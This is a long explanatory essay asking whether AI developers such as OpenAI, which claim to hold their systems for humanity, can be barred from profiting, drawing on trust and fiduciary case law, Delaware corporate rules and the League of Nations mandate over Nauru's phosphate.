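# Can AI developers be barred from profiting from systems they hold in public trust?

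## What it means to hold an AI system in trust for the public

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote in its 2018 Charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary is a person or body that must use certain powers for someone else's benefit, not its own. Trustees who manage a child's inheritance are fiduciaries, as are lawyers acting for clients. Courts have long made fiduciaries hand over money they earn from their position without permission. If the developer of a powerful AI system (the organisation that builds and controls it) holds that system on behalf of everyone, may its owners, managers and staff get rich from it, and what could stop them? Possible restraints range from the old rule against trustees profiting from their position to nonprofit charters, caps on investors' returns and boards whose members own no shares.

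Taken literally, the duty would require OpenAI to make every decision about its systems for humanity's benefit and to give up any gain that humanity had not somehow agreed to. But the word "primary" leaves room for secondary duties to other people, presumably investors. OpenAI's next sentence is also softer. The company expects to need "substantial resources" and promises to "minimize conflicts of interest among our employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit". Minimising a conflict is not usually enough for a trustee. Benjamin Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, uses a stricter list of responses to a conflict of loyalty: eliminate it, neutralise it or cease.

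It is not clear how much the Charter's fiduciary sentence still matters. *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), set out five principles for the company in April 2026 and left the sentence out. By June, OpenAI (2026) was describing its work as guided by those five. But the Charter stayed online, and in an October 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), who had been reviewing OpenAI's restructuring, OpenAI promised that the restructured company would publish the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. Delaware's attorney general secured a similar commitment, according to Delaware News (2025). Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that had opposed the restructuring, welcomed this in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). But it pointed out that another promise in the Charter, to stop competing with a safety-minded rival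 that gets close to artificial general intelligence first, would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not. The same presumably applies to the fiduciary sentence.

### Trusts, charities and companies

In a trust, one person (the settlor) hands property to another (the trustee), who must manage it for the benefit of a third (the beneficiary). "Fiduciary" is a broader term that includes agents and company directors as well as trustees. On Lange's account, a fiduciary has discretion over matters central to another person's welfare, and that person cannot adequately protect themselves. The fiduciary must also have undertaken, expressly or implicitly, to act in that person's interest, and the person must reasonably rely on that undertaking. Discretion over a vulnerable person is not sufficient without it, which is why employers are not fiduciaries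 of their employees despite having considerable discretion over their lives. A fiduciary owes duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour.

The Charter looks like a promising start on this test, since OpenAI made a written undertaking. But Lange argues that developers owe fiduciary duties to a different beneficiary, the people who use their assistants over weeks and months, and he stresses that such duties are owed to specific beneficiaries. Users and humanity may want different things. Someone who relies on a chatbot for work would probably like the next model now, while the public might be better off if the developer spent another three months testing it.

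Miller and Gold (2015) argue in *Fiduciary Governance* that most fiduciaries serve identifiable people, but some administer property or an institution for an abstract purpose, and different rules apply to them. This distinction offers a way to make sense of the idea that someone could be a fiduciary for humanity. For example, a private trust for people is invalid if nobody can identify its beneficiaries, while a charitable trust, which is property that someone has legally dedicated to a public purpose, fails if the founder meant it for particular people.

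The people who benefit from a charitable trust have no legal right to the benefit. In the Missouri case *State ex rel. Nixon v. Hutcherson*, the court distinguished charitable trusts from private ones by who can sue to enforce them. Beneficiaries enforce a private trust, while the attorney general ordinarily enforces a charitable one, though a person with a special interest in it sometimes can too. A charitable trust's purpose can also outlast the people it first benefits. Miller and Gold mention a trust that established the King's School in Canterbury, by one estimate 1,500 years ago. If a purpose becomes obsolete, as the care of retired fire-wagon horses did, a court can replace it with another.

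The Charter's sentence, then, is close to unworkable as a duty to persons, because nobody can determine what each human being is owed, but a duty to a purpose is at least familiar. OpenAI's agreement with California combines both kinds of duty, since the directors of its nonprofit owe duties to the nonprofit, to "the Mission" and to "the public beneficiaries". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

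Apostolos Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, finds it hard to see how a duty this broad can bind at all. Breadth alone is probably not fatal. Charitable purposes can be very wide: Vermont Legislature's *Charitable purposes; enforcement* includes the advancement of education and anything else "beneficial to the community". Vagueness is more of a problem. Miller and Gold require a purpose to be "tolerably clear", and people can disagree completely about whether a given release of a given model benefits humanity. Dorff and Whitmer (2025), in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, asked the company to spell out in its corporate charter what benefiting everyone means. (Both had signed an open letter against the restructuring.)

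An organisation with a public purpose can also be a corporation. A nonprofit is a corporation without owners. It may earn a surplus but may not pay it to the people who control it. Latsonas compares it to a friend who cycles the length of Japan to raise money for a library. She can use the donations to cover the cost of her trip, but the rest belongs to the library. OpenAI began as a nonprofit corporation in 2015, and its certificate of incorporation rules out "the private gain of any person".

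A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. Dorff and Whitmer point out that Delaware law lets the directors choose profit over purpose, and Latsonas adds that the Delaware courts have yet to define what the balance requires. OpenAI now combines this form with a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns part of a public benefit corporation and appoints its directors. Under OpenAI's agreement with California, those directors may consider only the mission when they deal with safety and security, but on other matters they balance it with shareholders' interests.

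### What counts as a gain

People can profit from an AI system in several ways, and a rule against one may not prevent the others. Suppose a laboratory has built a very capable model and says it holds the model for the public. The people who own or run the laboratory could still profit in the following ways.

| Kind of gain | What it might look like at the laboratory |
|---|---|
| Distributed profit | The laboratory pays its yearly surplus to its owners as dividends. |
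| Salary | The laboratory doubles the director's pay, and the surplus shrinks by that amount. |
| Rising share value | The laboratory pays no dividends, and the owners sell their shares for ten times what they paid. |
| Side deals | The laboratory buys its chips from a firm that the director partly owns. |
| Privileged use | The staff run the model for their own investment fund months before anyone else can use it. |
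| Influence | The director decides which governments get the model and how it answers political questions. |

A ban on dividends removes only the benefit in the first row of the table. If the laboratory becomes a nonprofit, it has no shares to sell, which removes the benefit in the third row as well. The director can still ask for a pay rise. If her salary is capped, she can still steer the chip contract to an insider, and if contracts with insiders are forbidden, the staff still have the model before everyone else. Even if the people running the laboratory made no money from it, they would still decide what the model refuses to do.

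Salary raises a different problem because people have to be paid to do the work. A rule can therefore forbid only pay above a reasonable level, and someone has to decide what is reasonable for a researcher whom three rival firms are trying to hire.

Side deals do not always look like corruption. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that two directors who joined OpenAI's boards after the restructuring, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. The group said only that this may create a conflict of interest. A director in that position could have a business interest in the price and timing of OpenAI's products without owning any OpenAI shares, and a rule limited to shareholdings would not cover that interest.

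Early or free access to a model is worth money even if no payment appears in the accounts. OpenAI's agreement with California gives this benefit to the public side by requiring the company to let the nonprofit use its models and research without charge, so far as the nonprofit reasonably needs them for the mission. A developer that reserved the same access for a sister company would be taking a large gain that a ban on paying out profits would not cover.

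Influence is the hardest kind of gain to handle, because a court can order a trustee to hand over money but not the effect of having shaped what millions of people read. In remarks published in Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman said the results "could be extremely dystopian" if one person or company used an extraordinarily powerful AI to press its worldview on everyone else. OpenAI promises in its Charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". That promise would need separate enforcement, since a developer could break it without making any money.

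### Two reasons for a constraint

One reason to want a constraint is to distribute the wealth fairly. If AGI did most economically valuable work, as in OpenAI's definition, much of the income people now earn by working could go to whoever owned the systems. Dorff and Whitmer say everyone should benefit in that case, a principle they take from OpenAI's own mission.

The other reason is to keep financial pressure out of safety decisions. Altman gave it in a 2017 interview that Latsonas quotes: "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders." An early version of OpenAI's mission statement included the same idea, that the company should work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The version in the tax filing for 2024 omits that phrase and, as Tufts management professor Alnoor Ebrahim noticed, the word "safely", though the wording of a tax form is weak evidence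 of how a company behaves.

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it did safety and security work. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls this "a real competitive cost". The episode suggests that caution puts the company at a disadvantage, which somebody there has to weigh. It can't show that money wins such arguments, because OpenAI gave no figure and did pause. Some of the disadvantage comes from rivalry rather than profit. A charity that wanted to be first would also lose ground by stopping, and OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge" to have any effect on how AI turns out.

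The two reasons, fairness and safety, can support different rules. The OpenAI Foundation has a stake in the company that Not For Private Gain put at close to $200 billion in September 2026. It also has a warrant, a right to further shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. These holdings are good for fairness, because a charity gets the money, but they raise a safety concern. A committee of the Foundation's board has the authority to halt a release, and Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed where the public might be better served by caution. Conversely, a board with no financial stake could make every safety decision while the shareholders kept all the profit.

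The main doubt about any such constraint is that these systems cost more than donors will give. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that its founders had chosen a public charity as the most effective way to pursue the mission. By 2019, according to Latsonas, the company was saying that it needed billions of dollars and had not raised enough as a nonprofit. If donors cannot cover the cost, investors are barred from profiting and no government provides the money, then either nobody will build the system or a developer that never promised to benefit humanity will build it.

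## The legal rule that a trustee may not profit

The no-profit rule of English trust law is the oldest of these restraints. A fiduciary must hand over any unauthorised gain made through the position, even an honest gain that harmed nobody. The court orders an account of profits, which requires the fiduciary to pay the total gain, whereas damages compensate a claimant for a loss.

A claimant must show that the defendant was a fiduciary and made a gain connected with that position. The defendant can avoid liability by showing that the person they served knew all the important facts and agreed to the gain. Good intentions are no defence. In the House of Lords case *Regal (Hastings) Ltd v Gulliver* (1942), Lord Russell said that liability came from "the mere fact of a profit".

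Regal owned a cinema in Hastings and wanted to lease two more through a subsidiary. The landlord wanted the subsidiary to have £5,000 of paid-up capital, and Regal could afford only £2,000, so several directors bought shares in the subsidiary themselves. They soon sold the shares at a profit of nearly £3 each. The directors had to pay this profit to Regal, although Regal could not have bought the shares itself. By then Regal had new owners, who in effect got back part of the price they had paid. The company's solicitor had also bought shares, but he kept his profit because the board had asked him to buy them.

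### Honest trustees who had to pay

The leading early case is *Keech v Sandford* (1726). A trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the lease was about to expire, he asked the landlord to renew it for the child. The landlord refused because he could not have enforced the terms against a child, and the trustee then took a new lease for himself. Lord King, the Lord Chancellor, ordered him to transfer the lease to the child and account for the profits.

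Lord King accepted that this might seem hard on the trustee, who was "the only person of all mankind" who could not have the lease. But he thought that few trusts would get their leases renewed if trustees could take for themselves the leases that landlords refused to renew for the trust. A court can't easily distinguish a trustee who pressed hard for a renewal from one who asked once and hoped for a refusal.

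An American court reached a similar result in *Meinhard v. Salmon*, a case that Latsonas uses to test OpenAI's promise to humanity. Two men had leased and developed a property together. As the lease was ending, the landlord offered one of them a more valuable deal, and he took it without telling the other. The court ruled that he had to share the deal with the other man.

The hardest case for the rule is probably the House of Lords' decision in *Phipps v Boardman* (1966), usually called *Boardman v Phipps*. A family trust owned 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in a struggling textile company. Tom Boardman, the trust's solicitor, and one of the beneficiaries thought they could turn the company around. The trustees had no power to buy more shares and did not want to. Boardman and the beneficiary used their connection with the trust to learn about the company's affairs, then bought nearly all the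 remaining shares with their own money. They reorganised the company and sold some of its assets. They made about £75,000, and the trust made about £47,000 on its existing shares.

Another beneficiary sued for his portion of the £75,000 and won, by three votes to two. Boardman had written to the beneficiaries about his plans, but the courts found that he had not told this one enough. The majority also thought Boardman had a possible conflict of interest. He wanted the shares himself, and if the trustees had changed their minds about buying them, they would have asked him whether to seek a court's permission. Lord Upjohn, dissenting, thought this conflict too remote to matter.

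The trial judge had given Boardman and his partner a generous payment for their work, known as an equitable allowance, and the House of Lords left it in place. The Court of Appeal's *Recovery Partners GP Limited & Anor. v Irakli Rukhadze & Ors* (2023) recounts the trial judge's reasoning that the beneficiaries would otherwise have had to pay an expert to do the same work.

### Who owns a secret commission

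English judges long disagreed about who owns a bribe or secret commission that a fiduciary takes. Some held that the fiduciary merely owes the principal (the person or body served) an equal sum, while others held that the money belongs to the principal from the start.

In *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners* (2014), the UK Supreme Court settled whether an agent holds a secret commission on trust for its principal. Cedar was negotiating for investors who wanted to buy the Monte Carlo Grand Hotel. The investors paid €211.5 million, not knowing that the sellers had agreed to pay Cedar €10 million. The court ruled that Cedar had held the commission on trust for the investors.

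Whether the principal owns the money or is only owed it matters if the fiduciary goes bankrupt or invests the money well. In a bankruptcy, a principal who is only owed €10 million must claim alongside the other creditors, while one who owns the money can take it ahead of them. If the fiduciary used the money to buy a house that has since doubled in value, a principal who owns the money can claim the house.

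### Rukhadze v Recovery Partners

The UK Supreme Court returned to the no-profit rule in 2025, when three businessmen asked it to let fiduciaries keep profits they would have made anyway.

The case began when the Georgian billionaire Arkadi Patarkatsishvili died in 2008, leaving assets scattered across several countries. Salford Capital Partners began helping his family find and recover them. Irakli Rukhadze led much of this work with two colleagues, but he fell out with Eugene Jaffe, Salford's owner. In May 2011 the family told Jaffe that it no longer wanted his firm. Rukhadze and one colleague resigned the next day, and the other colleague also left. The three continued the work for the family and in October 2012 signed a contract that would pay them only if they recovered at least $500 million, which they did.

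Salford's successors sued in 2016. The trial judge found that the men had been disloyal before they left, because they had let the family know that they would do the work if it dropped Salford. She did not find them dishonest, and she could not say that they had caused the family to drop Salford. The Court of Appeal noted that they could have competed for the work after resigning if they had done nothing disloyal beforehand.

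Taylor Wessing's (2025) note on *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners* puts the profits at $179 million and the judgment at $134 million plus interest. The Court of Appeal gives a lower maximum of $129,576,750 plus interest. A later ruling on the value of one asset may explain the difference. Either way, the defendants kept a quarter of the profits as an allowance for their work, about $45 million on the law firm's figure.

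Rukhadze's team had wanted more, because Jaffe had been willing to give them about half the profits before the two sides split. The claimants wanted them to get nothing. The judge found that the men had worked extremely hard and that the family would have recovered somewhat less without them. She valued their services in the tens of millions of dollars and settled on 25%. The Court of Appeal thought she could properly have given the earlier understanding more weight as evidence of what the work was worth. But it upheld her figure, since a fiduciary who got the full amount would have lost nothing by being disloyal.

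In *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025), the defendants asked the UK Supreme Court to adopt a "but for" test of causation, under which they would keep their profit if they could have made it without breaching their duty. This would have meant departing from *Regal* and *Boardman*, so seven judges heard the appeal, and all seven dismissed it.

Lord Briggs, writing for four of the judges, said that a fiduciary's profits belong to the principal from the moment the fiduciary makes them. Handing them over is part of a fiduciary's role, and the principal does not have to prove another wrong first. The purpose is to deter fiduciaries from giving in to temptation, and they would have less reason to behave well if they could defend a claim by showing that they could have made the same money properly. Lord Briggs also thought that the allowance dealt adequately with harsh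 cases.

The other three judges reached the same result for different reasons. Lord Leggatt thought a "but for" test was already part of the law, and that the defendants failed it because they would have made none of these profits without their breaches. Lord Burrows treated the account of profits as a remedy for a wrong, but would not let defendants subtract what they might have earned lawfully. Lady Rose said that Parliament had recently codified directors' duties in the Companies Act 2006, and that any change this large was a matter for Parliament.

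The case was therefore not a severe test of the rule. *Accounting for Profits (2025)*, a note in the Cambridge Law Journal, suggests the court might have been tempted to reconsider the rule for an honest fiduciary who invested their own money and made profits for the principal that nobody else could have made. Even then, it describes a change as "highly unlikely". The note is more critical of the allowance, whose basis it calls "opaque". Lord Briggs saw some value in the uncertainty because a fiduciary who cannot predict the allowance has more to fear, but the note finds this argument unconvincing.

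The allowance matters a great deal if the profits are very large. If a judge sets it as a percentage of the profits, a person will receive ten times as much for the same work when the profits are ten times larger. A quarter of a leading AI company's profits could make a few people extraordinarily rich. But judges don't have to use a percentage, and they could award a sum closer to a salary.

A fiduciary also cannot avoid the rule by calling the gain a fee. In *Fisher v Dinwoodie* (2026), Christopher Fisher had run a tailoring business with another man and held half the shares on trust for him. A lower court had ordered Fisher to hand over £220,364 he had taken from the companies, mostly as what he called fees, interest and expenses, with no allowance for his work. According to Solicitors Journal's *Fisher v Dinwoodie*, the High Court agreed that fees for genuine work can count as profits,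 but allowed his appeal in part, on the allowance and on one payment he denied receiving.

### Permission

A fiduciary can keep a gain with permission. The person who sets up a trust can authorise the trustee's pay in the trust deed. Traditionally, a trustee could not charge for work without such a clause, but under the Trustee Act 2000 many professional trustees in England can charge a reasonable amount anyway. Parliament did not extend that general right to trustees of charities.

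A trustee can also ask the beneficiaries for permission, but they must be adults who know the relevant facts. According to Taylor Wessing, Lord Leggatt stressed in *Rukhadze* that consent must be actual, not hypothetical, so it is no defence that a beneficiary would have said yes. If some beneficiaries are children, or the trustee cannot find them all, the trustee can ask a court instead.

A developer with a duty to the public would need billions of people, including children, to give informed consent to its profit, and most of them have never studied the technology. Few people who accept a chatbot's terms have read them, and none of them can consent for anyone else. Treating the duty as one to a purpose, as charity law does, doesn't help much, because a purpose cannot consent.

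In practice, public officials consent for the public. In England, for example, the Charity Commission can authorise a payment to a charity's trustee. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California is perhaps the closest an AI developer has come to getting such consent. But California's attorney general answers to Californians, while OpenAI wrote that its duty was to humanity.

### Delaware's softer rule

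OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, are both Delaware companies, and Delaware law is much more relaxed about directors' conflicts than English trust law. Section 144 of Delaware's General Corporation Law allows a company to do business with one of its own directors, or with another firm in which a director has an interest. The deal is protected if the director discloses the important facts and enough disinterested directors approve it in good faith, if disinterested shareholders approve it in an informed vote, or if it is shown to be fair to the company, even without approval.

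Lawyers say that such approval "cleanses" a transaction. Before 2025, courts could still apply some scrutiny to a cleansed deal, particularly if it involved a controlling shareholder. In March 2025, Delaware's legislature amended the law to rule out damages and other court remedies over the conflict if the parties follow the statutory steps. If most of the board has a conflict, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve the deal. The amendments also make it harder to challenge a listed company's finding that a director is independent.

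In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, a shareholder argued that the amendments took away part of the Court of Chancery's constitutional power to do justice in such cases. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendments in 2026.

The contrast with England is less stark for companies than for trusts, because an English board can also authorise a director's conflict under the Companies Act 2006. The main difference arises when nobody has given permission. A Delaware director can still argue that the deal was fair, whereas the directors of Regal could not have kept their profit by proving that they had benefited the company.

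### Whether fairness should be a defence

Under American trust law's "no further inquiry" rule, a beneficiary could undo a transaction if the trustee had a conflict of interest, and the court would not ask whether the transaction had been a good one. John Langbein, a Yale law professor, argued in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (2005) for replacing the duty to act in the beneficiary's *sole* interest with a duty to act in the beneficiary's *best* interest. A trustee with a conflict could then defend the transaction, but would have to prove that it was prudent and served the beneficiary best.

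Langbein's argument was partly historical. The old English Court of Chancery was bad at finding facts because it relied on written evidence and did not watch witnesses being questioned. A blanket ban made sense if the court was unlikely to catch a lying trustee. Modern courts can order people to hand over documents and can hear cross-examination, and professional trustees keep detailed records. Langbein also pointed out that the law already had large exceptions. Banks that act as trustees, for example, can often invest trust money in their own funds. He thought that if beneficiaries gain from such conflicts, the rule sometimes hurts the people it is supposed to protect.

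Melanie Leslie's *In Defense of the No Further Inquiry Rule* (2005) replied that trust beneficiaries are much less able than shareholders to protect themselves. Shareholders can sell, and they can tell from a falling share price that something is wrong. A beneficiary usually can't leave, may know little about finance and depends on the trustee for information. A trustee who expects to defend a deal can also write the records with that defence in mind. The strict rule is cheap to apply, and an honest trustee who finds a good deal can ask for permission first.

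Leslie's argument is more convincing for AI developers, at least where someone can give permission in advance. Outsiders know far less than a laboratory's staff about what a model can do or why the laboratory chose one supplier over another, so it would be very difficult to prove years later that a deal was not in the public's best interest. But Langbein's worry is also justified, because the industry has few suppliers of advanced chips and few people who understand them. If nobody could grant exceptions, a strict rule could stop a laboratory from making a purchase it badly needs.

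### A director with a stake in a supplier

Suppose a small company that makes cooling equipment for data centres pitches its product to an AI laboratory. One of the laboratory's directors is impressed and privately buys 2% of the company for $200,000. She mentions this to the chief executive over lunch but does not tell the board. The laboratory then places a $40 million order, which saves it $6 million compared with the next-best bid. A larger firm buys the supplier, and the director sells her shares for $5 million.

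Under the English rule she owes the laboratory $4.8 million, because she is its fiduciary, she found the investment through her position and the board did not consent. It does not matter that the laboratory saved money. It also would not help her to show that she had read about the supplier in a newspaper and would have bought the shares anyway. If she put the proceeds into a house, the laboratory could probably claim the house. If she had spent her weekends improving the supplier's design, a court might let her keep something for that work, though less if she had hidden the stake on purpose.

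The answer is less clear if she bought the shares before she joined the laboratory, because any rise in their value before she became a director would have had nothing to do with the position. She would still have a conflict when the order came up, and a court might have to work out how much of her gain came from the order.

In Delaware she could have kept all $4.8 million by telling the board before the order and getting her disinterested colleagues to approve it. Even without approval, she could use the $6 million saving as evidence that the order was fair. The laboratory might still bring a separate claim that she had taken an investment opportunity that belonged to it.

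Under the English rule, which sounds tougher, the $4.8 million goes to the laboratory. That money serves a public purpose if the laboratory is a charity, but it benefits shareholders if the laboratory is an ordinary company. The director owes her duty to the company, so the rule stops her from taking the company's profits but doesn't stop the company from making them. To bar the laboratory itself from profiting, a court would have to treat the laboratory as the fiduciary.

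### Whether the developer itself could be a fiduciary

Courts sometimes recognize new fiduciary relationships, but usually only when the duty is owed to an identifiable person or group. In *Alberta v Elder Advocates of Alberta Society* (2011), nursing home residents claimed that the provincial government owed them a fiduciary duty over what it charged them. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected that part of their claim. It required an undertaking to act in the best interests of a defined person or class of people, and said that a government rarely gives one because it has to weigh everyone's interests. A duty to all of humanity raises the same difficulty.

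In one older English case, *Reading v Attorney-General* (1951), an army sergeant had to give up a profit he had made from his public position. Smugglers in Cairo had paid him about £20,000 to ride in uniform on their lorries so that the police would not search them. The Crown took the money, and the House of Lords let the Crown keep it even though the Crown had lost nothing. OpenAI's situation is different because the sergeant worked for the Crown, which had given him the uniform, whereas humanity did not appoint OpenAI to any position.

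A duty to users is easier to defend. Jack Balkin, another Yale law professor, argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that companies that collect personal data should owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. He compared these companies to doctors and lawyers, who also learn a great deal about people who know little about them. An AI assistant that remembers someone's medical worries and money problems fits this description at least as well as a social network.

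Lina Khan and David Pozen (2019) objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* that the directors of a company like Facebook already owe duties to its shareholders under Delaware law. A company that relies on advertising makes more money when people spend longer on its site and reveal more about themselves. Khan and Pozen doubted that such a company could be as loyal to its users as a doctor is to patients. They also feared that calling these companies fiduciaries would make their business model respectable and draw attention away from stronger measures, such as competition law.

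Balkin answered in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must obey the law while they pursue profit, so a legal duty to users would limit what directors could do for shareholders, as other regulation does. This seems right about the law, but directors would still have an incentive to do as little for users as the duty allows.

Balkin's proposal would not stop developers from profiting, because he accepts that information fiduciaries will make money from their users' data and objects only when they betray users' trust to do it. The full no-profit rule would be far stricter. If a court decided that OpenAI held its models for humanity, an account of profits would start with everything it had earned from them, less its costs and perhaps an allowance. OpenAI would presumably reply that it had permission. Latsonas notes that the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved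 the 2025 restructuring, after which investors and employees held ordinary stock.

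## League of Nations mandates and the phosphate of Nauru

Courts rarely treat a whole organisation as a trustee for a population, but several governments once accepted a role close to that. After the First World War, the Allies had to decide what to do with Germany's colonies and much of the Ottoman Empire. Australia, New Zealand and South Africa wanted to annex the territories near them, while US President Woodrow Wilson wanted the new League of Nations to oversee all the former German and Ottoman territories. They compromised on mandates, territories that a state (the mandatory) governed on behalf of the inhabitants under League supervision.

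*Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations*, as reproduced by the United Nations, described the well-being and development of peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" as "a sacred trust of civilization". "Advanced nations" would act as their tutors, and most of the inhabitants had no say in the arrangement.

Article 22 divided the territories into three groups, later known as A, B and C mandates. The A mandates were former Ottoman lands such as Syria and Palestine, which the League provisionally recognised as independent nations in need of advice. The B mandates were mostly in Central Africa. The mandatory ruled them directly, but it had to suppress the slave trade and give all League members equal opportunities to trade, and it could not build military bases. The C mandates included South West Africa (now Namibia) and several Pacific islands. A mandatory could govern these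 as "integral portions" of its own territory, and it had to protect the inhabitants but did not have to offer other League members equal trade.

Each mandatory sent the League an annual report. The Permanent Mandates Commission, a panel of experts, examined the reports, questioned the mandatory's representative and advised the League's Council. The Commission could not give orders and did not inspect the territories. Inhabitants could petition it, but only through the government they were complaining about.

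After the Second World War, the United Nations replaced the mandate system with trusteeship. Most of the remaining mandates became trust territories, though South Africa refused to place South West Africa under trusteeship. The UN's Trusteeship Council had stronger powers than the League's commission because it could send missions to a territory and hear from its inhabitants.

### What the texts forbade

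Article 22 implicitly ruled out annexation, since a state that governs on someone else's behalf does not own the territory. In its 1950 opinion on South West Africa, the International Court of Justice described non-annexation and the sacred trust as the two basic principles of the mandate system. The B mandates also restricted trade preferences.

Article 22 did not expressly bar a state from profiting from a territory it governed under mandate. Nauru's C mandate required the governing state to promote the inhabitants' well-being "to the utmost", but it contained no equivalent of the no-profit rule that binds a private trustee.

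The Mandates Commission tried to set a rule on profits in 1923. The Republic of Nauru (1990) recounted the discussion in its written case against Australia, a litigant's document that nonetheless quotes the commission's minutes at length. William Rappard, the commission's secretary, argued that a tutor's work had to be disinterested. The commission then declared that a mandatory should not run a commercial enterprise in the territory and credit the profits to its own central budget. Pierre Orts, a Belgian member, thought that what was happening in Nauru might violate this principle. But a government could comply with the wording by ensuring that the enterprise made no profit.

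Frederick Lugard, a former governor of Nigeria who also sat on the commission, warned in the same discussion that a mandate without disinterestedness would be annexation in disguise. This is a little surprising, because Lugard is famous for arguing that both sides could gain from colonial rule. In *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa* (1922), he argued that a colonial power had duties both to the people it ruled and to the wider world, which needed the tropics' raw materials. European industry would get cotton and palm oil, and Africans would get railways, markets and better government.

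A private trustee could not rely on this argument without permission. It also assumes that the ruling power can fairly divide gains in which it has a share. Lugard thought the inhabitants had no right to withhold their resources from the world, but he did not think the ruling power was entitled to keep them for itself. The arrangement in Nauru would have failed that test too, because three governments reserved almost all the phosphate for their own farmers.

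### Phosphate at cost

Nauru is an island of 21 square kilometres just south of the equator. In 1900 an English company discovered that its central plateau was rich in phosphate rock, which is used to make fertiliser. Australia and New Zealand badly needed the phosphate because their soils are short of phosphorus. Australian troops took the island from Germany in 1914, and at the Paris peace conference Australia's prime minister, Billy Hughes, tried to keep it. In a message for him to use with the British, his cabinet described Nauru as "the one island whose receipts exceed its expenditure".

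Britain, Australia and New Zealand signed an agreement on Nauru's phosphate on 2 July 1919, more than a year before the League conferred the mandate. Under the agreement, reproduced in Australia's *Nauru Island Agreement Act 1919*, three commissioners, one from each country, would own the deposits and run the mine. Britain and Australia could each take 42% of the phosphate and New Zealand 16%, for use on their own farms.

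The commissioners had to sell phosphate to the three countries at a price that covered costs, including mining, management, governing the island, interest on capital and a fund for repaying that capital. They could sell anything the three countries didn't need to other buyers at the best price available. The agreement created one trust, under which the commissioners would hold any surplus "in trust for the three Governments". It provided for the education of children on the island but contained no promises to the landowners.

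Hughes told the Australian parliament that farmers would get phosphate at cost price. In New Zealand, the Evening Post article *Nauru Island* (1919) assured farmers that they would not have to pay "a scarcity price". Some British politicians objected to the agreement. The former prime minister H. H. Asquith thought it contradicted the Covenant, and Parliament approved it only "subject to the provisions of Article 22", an addition that had little practical effect.

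The governments bought out the existing mining company for £3.5 million. They treated this money as a loan to the commissioners, who repaid it from phosphate sales with interest at 6%. "Cost" therefore included a return for the governments, and a substantial one in the early years. In 1924–25 the average cost of phosphate from Nauru and neighbouring Ocean Island was 23 shillings and 7 pence a ton, of which 9 shillings and 6 pence went on interest and repayment of capital. (There were 12 pence in a shilling and 20 shillings in a pound.)

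The royalty paid to Nauruans was threepence a ton from 1921, with twopence going to the landowner and a penny to a trust fund. They also received a single payment of £20 an acre for land. In 1927 the royalty rose to sevenpence halfpenny a ton and the land payment to £40 an acre. But the 1927 law also let the commissioners lease any phosphate land and mine it to any depth, which left the owners with no bargaining power. In 1925 the island's first Administrator had tried to limit mining to a depth of 20 feet so that the land would be easier to restore, but the commissioners protested and Australia blocked the limit.

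### Who gained from the low price

Kenneth Walker, an economist who had advised Nauru since the 1960s, estimated Nauru's losses for the court case. He compared the cost price of its phosphate with the price of phosphate from Makatea, in French Polynesia. Makatea's phosphate was slightly lower in quality, and the island was about as far from the same markets. His estimates for 1938–39 imply roughly the following, in Australian pounds.

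| | Per ton | For 930,000 tons |
|---|---|---|
| Price of similar phosphate from Makatea | 37 shillings | £1,720,000 |
| Cost price of Nauru phosphate | about 12 shillings | £560,000 |
| Discount to buyers in the three countries | about 25 shillings | £1,160,000 |
| Payment to Nauruans, included in the cost price | about 8 pence | £31,000 |

The discount was worth more than 35 times the payment to Nauruans. Walker put the loss from 1920 to 1965 at £91 million. The commissioners paid £8.6 million in royalties, including payments to Australia for running the island and to a German company for its old mining rights.

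These estimates come from one side's expert, who was also Nauru's honorary consul in Sydney. He had no reliable Makatea price for the late 1930s and assumed the price had stayed constant. He also assumed Nauru could have sold the same amount at the higher price, though so much extra phosphate on the open market might have pushed the price down. By his own figures, buyers paid more than double the Makatea price in 1920–21 and somewhat above it for the next two years, before the mine grew and its costs fell.

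The phosphate was sold below the market price, and the governments knew it. In 1947 officials discussed selling it at the market price and using the commissioners' extra profits to increase subsidies to farmers. This would have cost the farmers nothing, which suggests that the low price was already working as a subsidy. France had complained in the 1930s, when Australia and New Zealand stopped buying from Makatea, that the three governments were taking a direct profit from the mandate. In the mid-1960s the three governments finally accepted the Makatea price as a fair measure of what Nauru's phosphate was worth.

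A trustee can therefore benefit from what it holds without showing a profit, by selling it cheaply to people it favours. An account of profits would have shown little in the commissioners' books beyond the 6% interest. Finding the rest of the benefit would have required comparing the commissioners' price with the market price, as Walker did.

### What the supervisors could see

In 1922 the Mandates Commission told the League's Council that it feared the mandatory power would put exploiting Nauru's wealth ahead of the people's interests. In the 1930s it repeatedly asked what would happen when the phosphate ran out. Australia's representative said in 1937 that the deposits might last 300 years. The estimate fell to 230 or 240 years in 1938, and to between 80 and 100 by 1939.

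The commission also asked whether farmers could use the land after mining. Australia answered in 1935 that there was "apparently" no obligation to restore it. Mining left bare coral pinnacles on which almost nothing would grow, and about four-fifths of the island was phosphate land.

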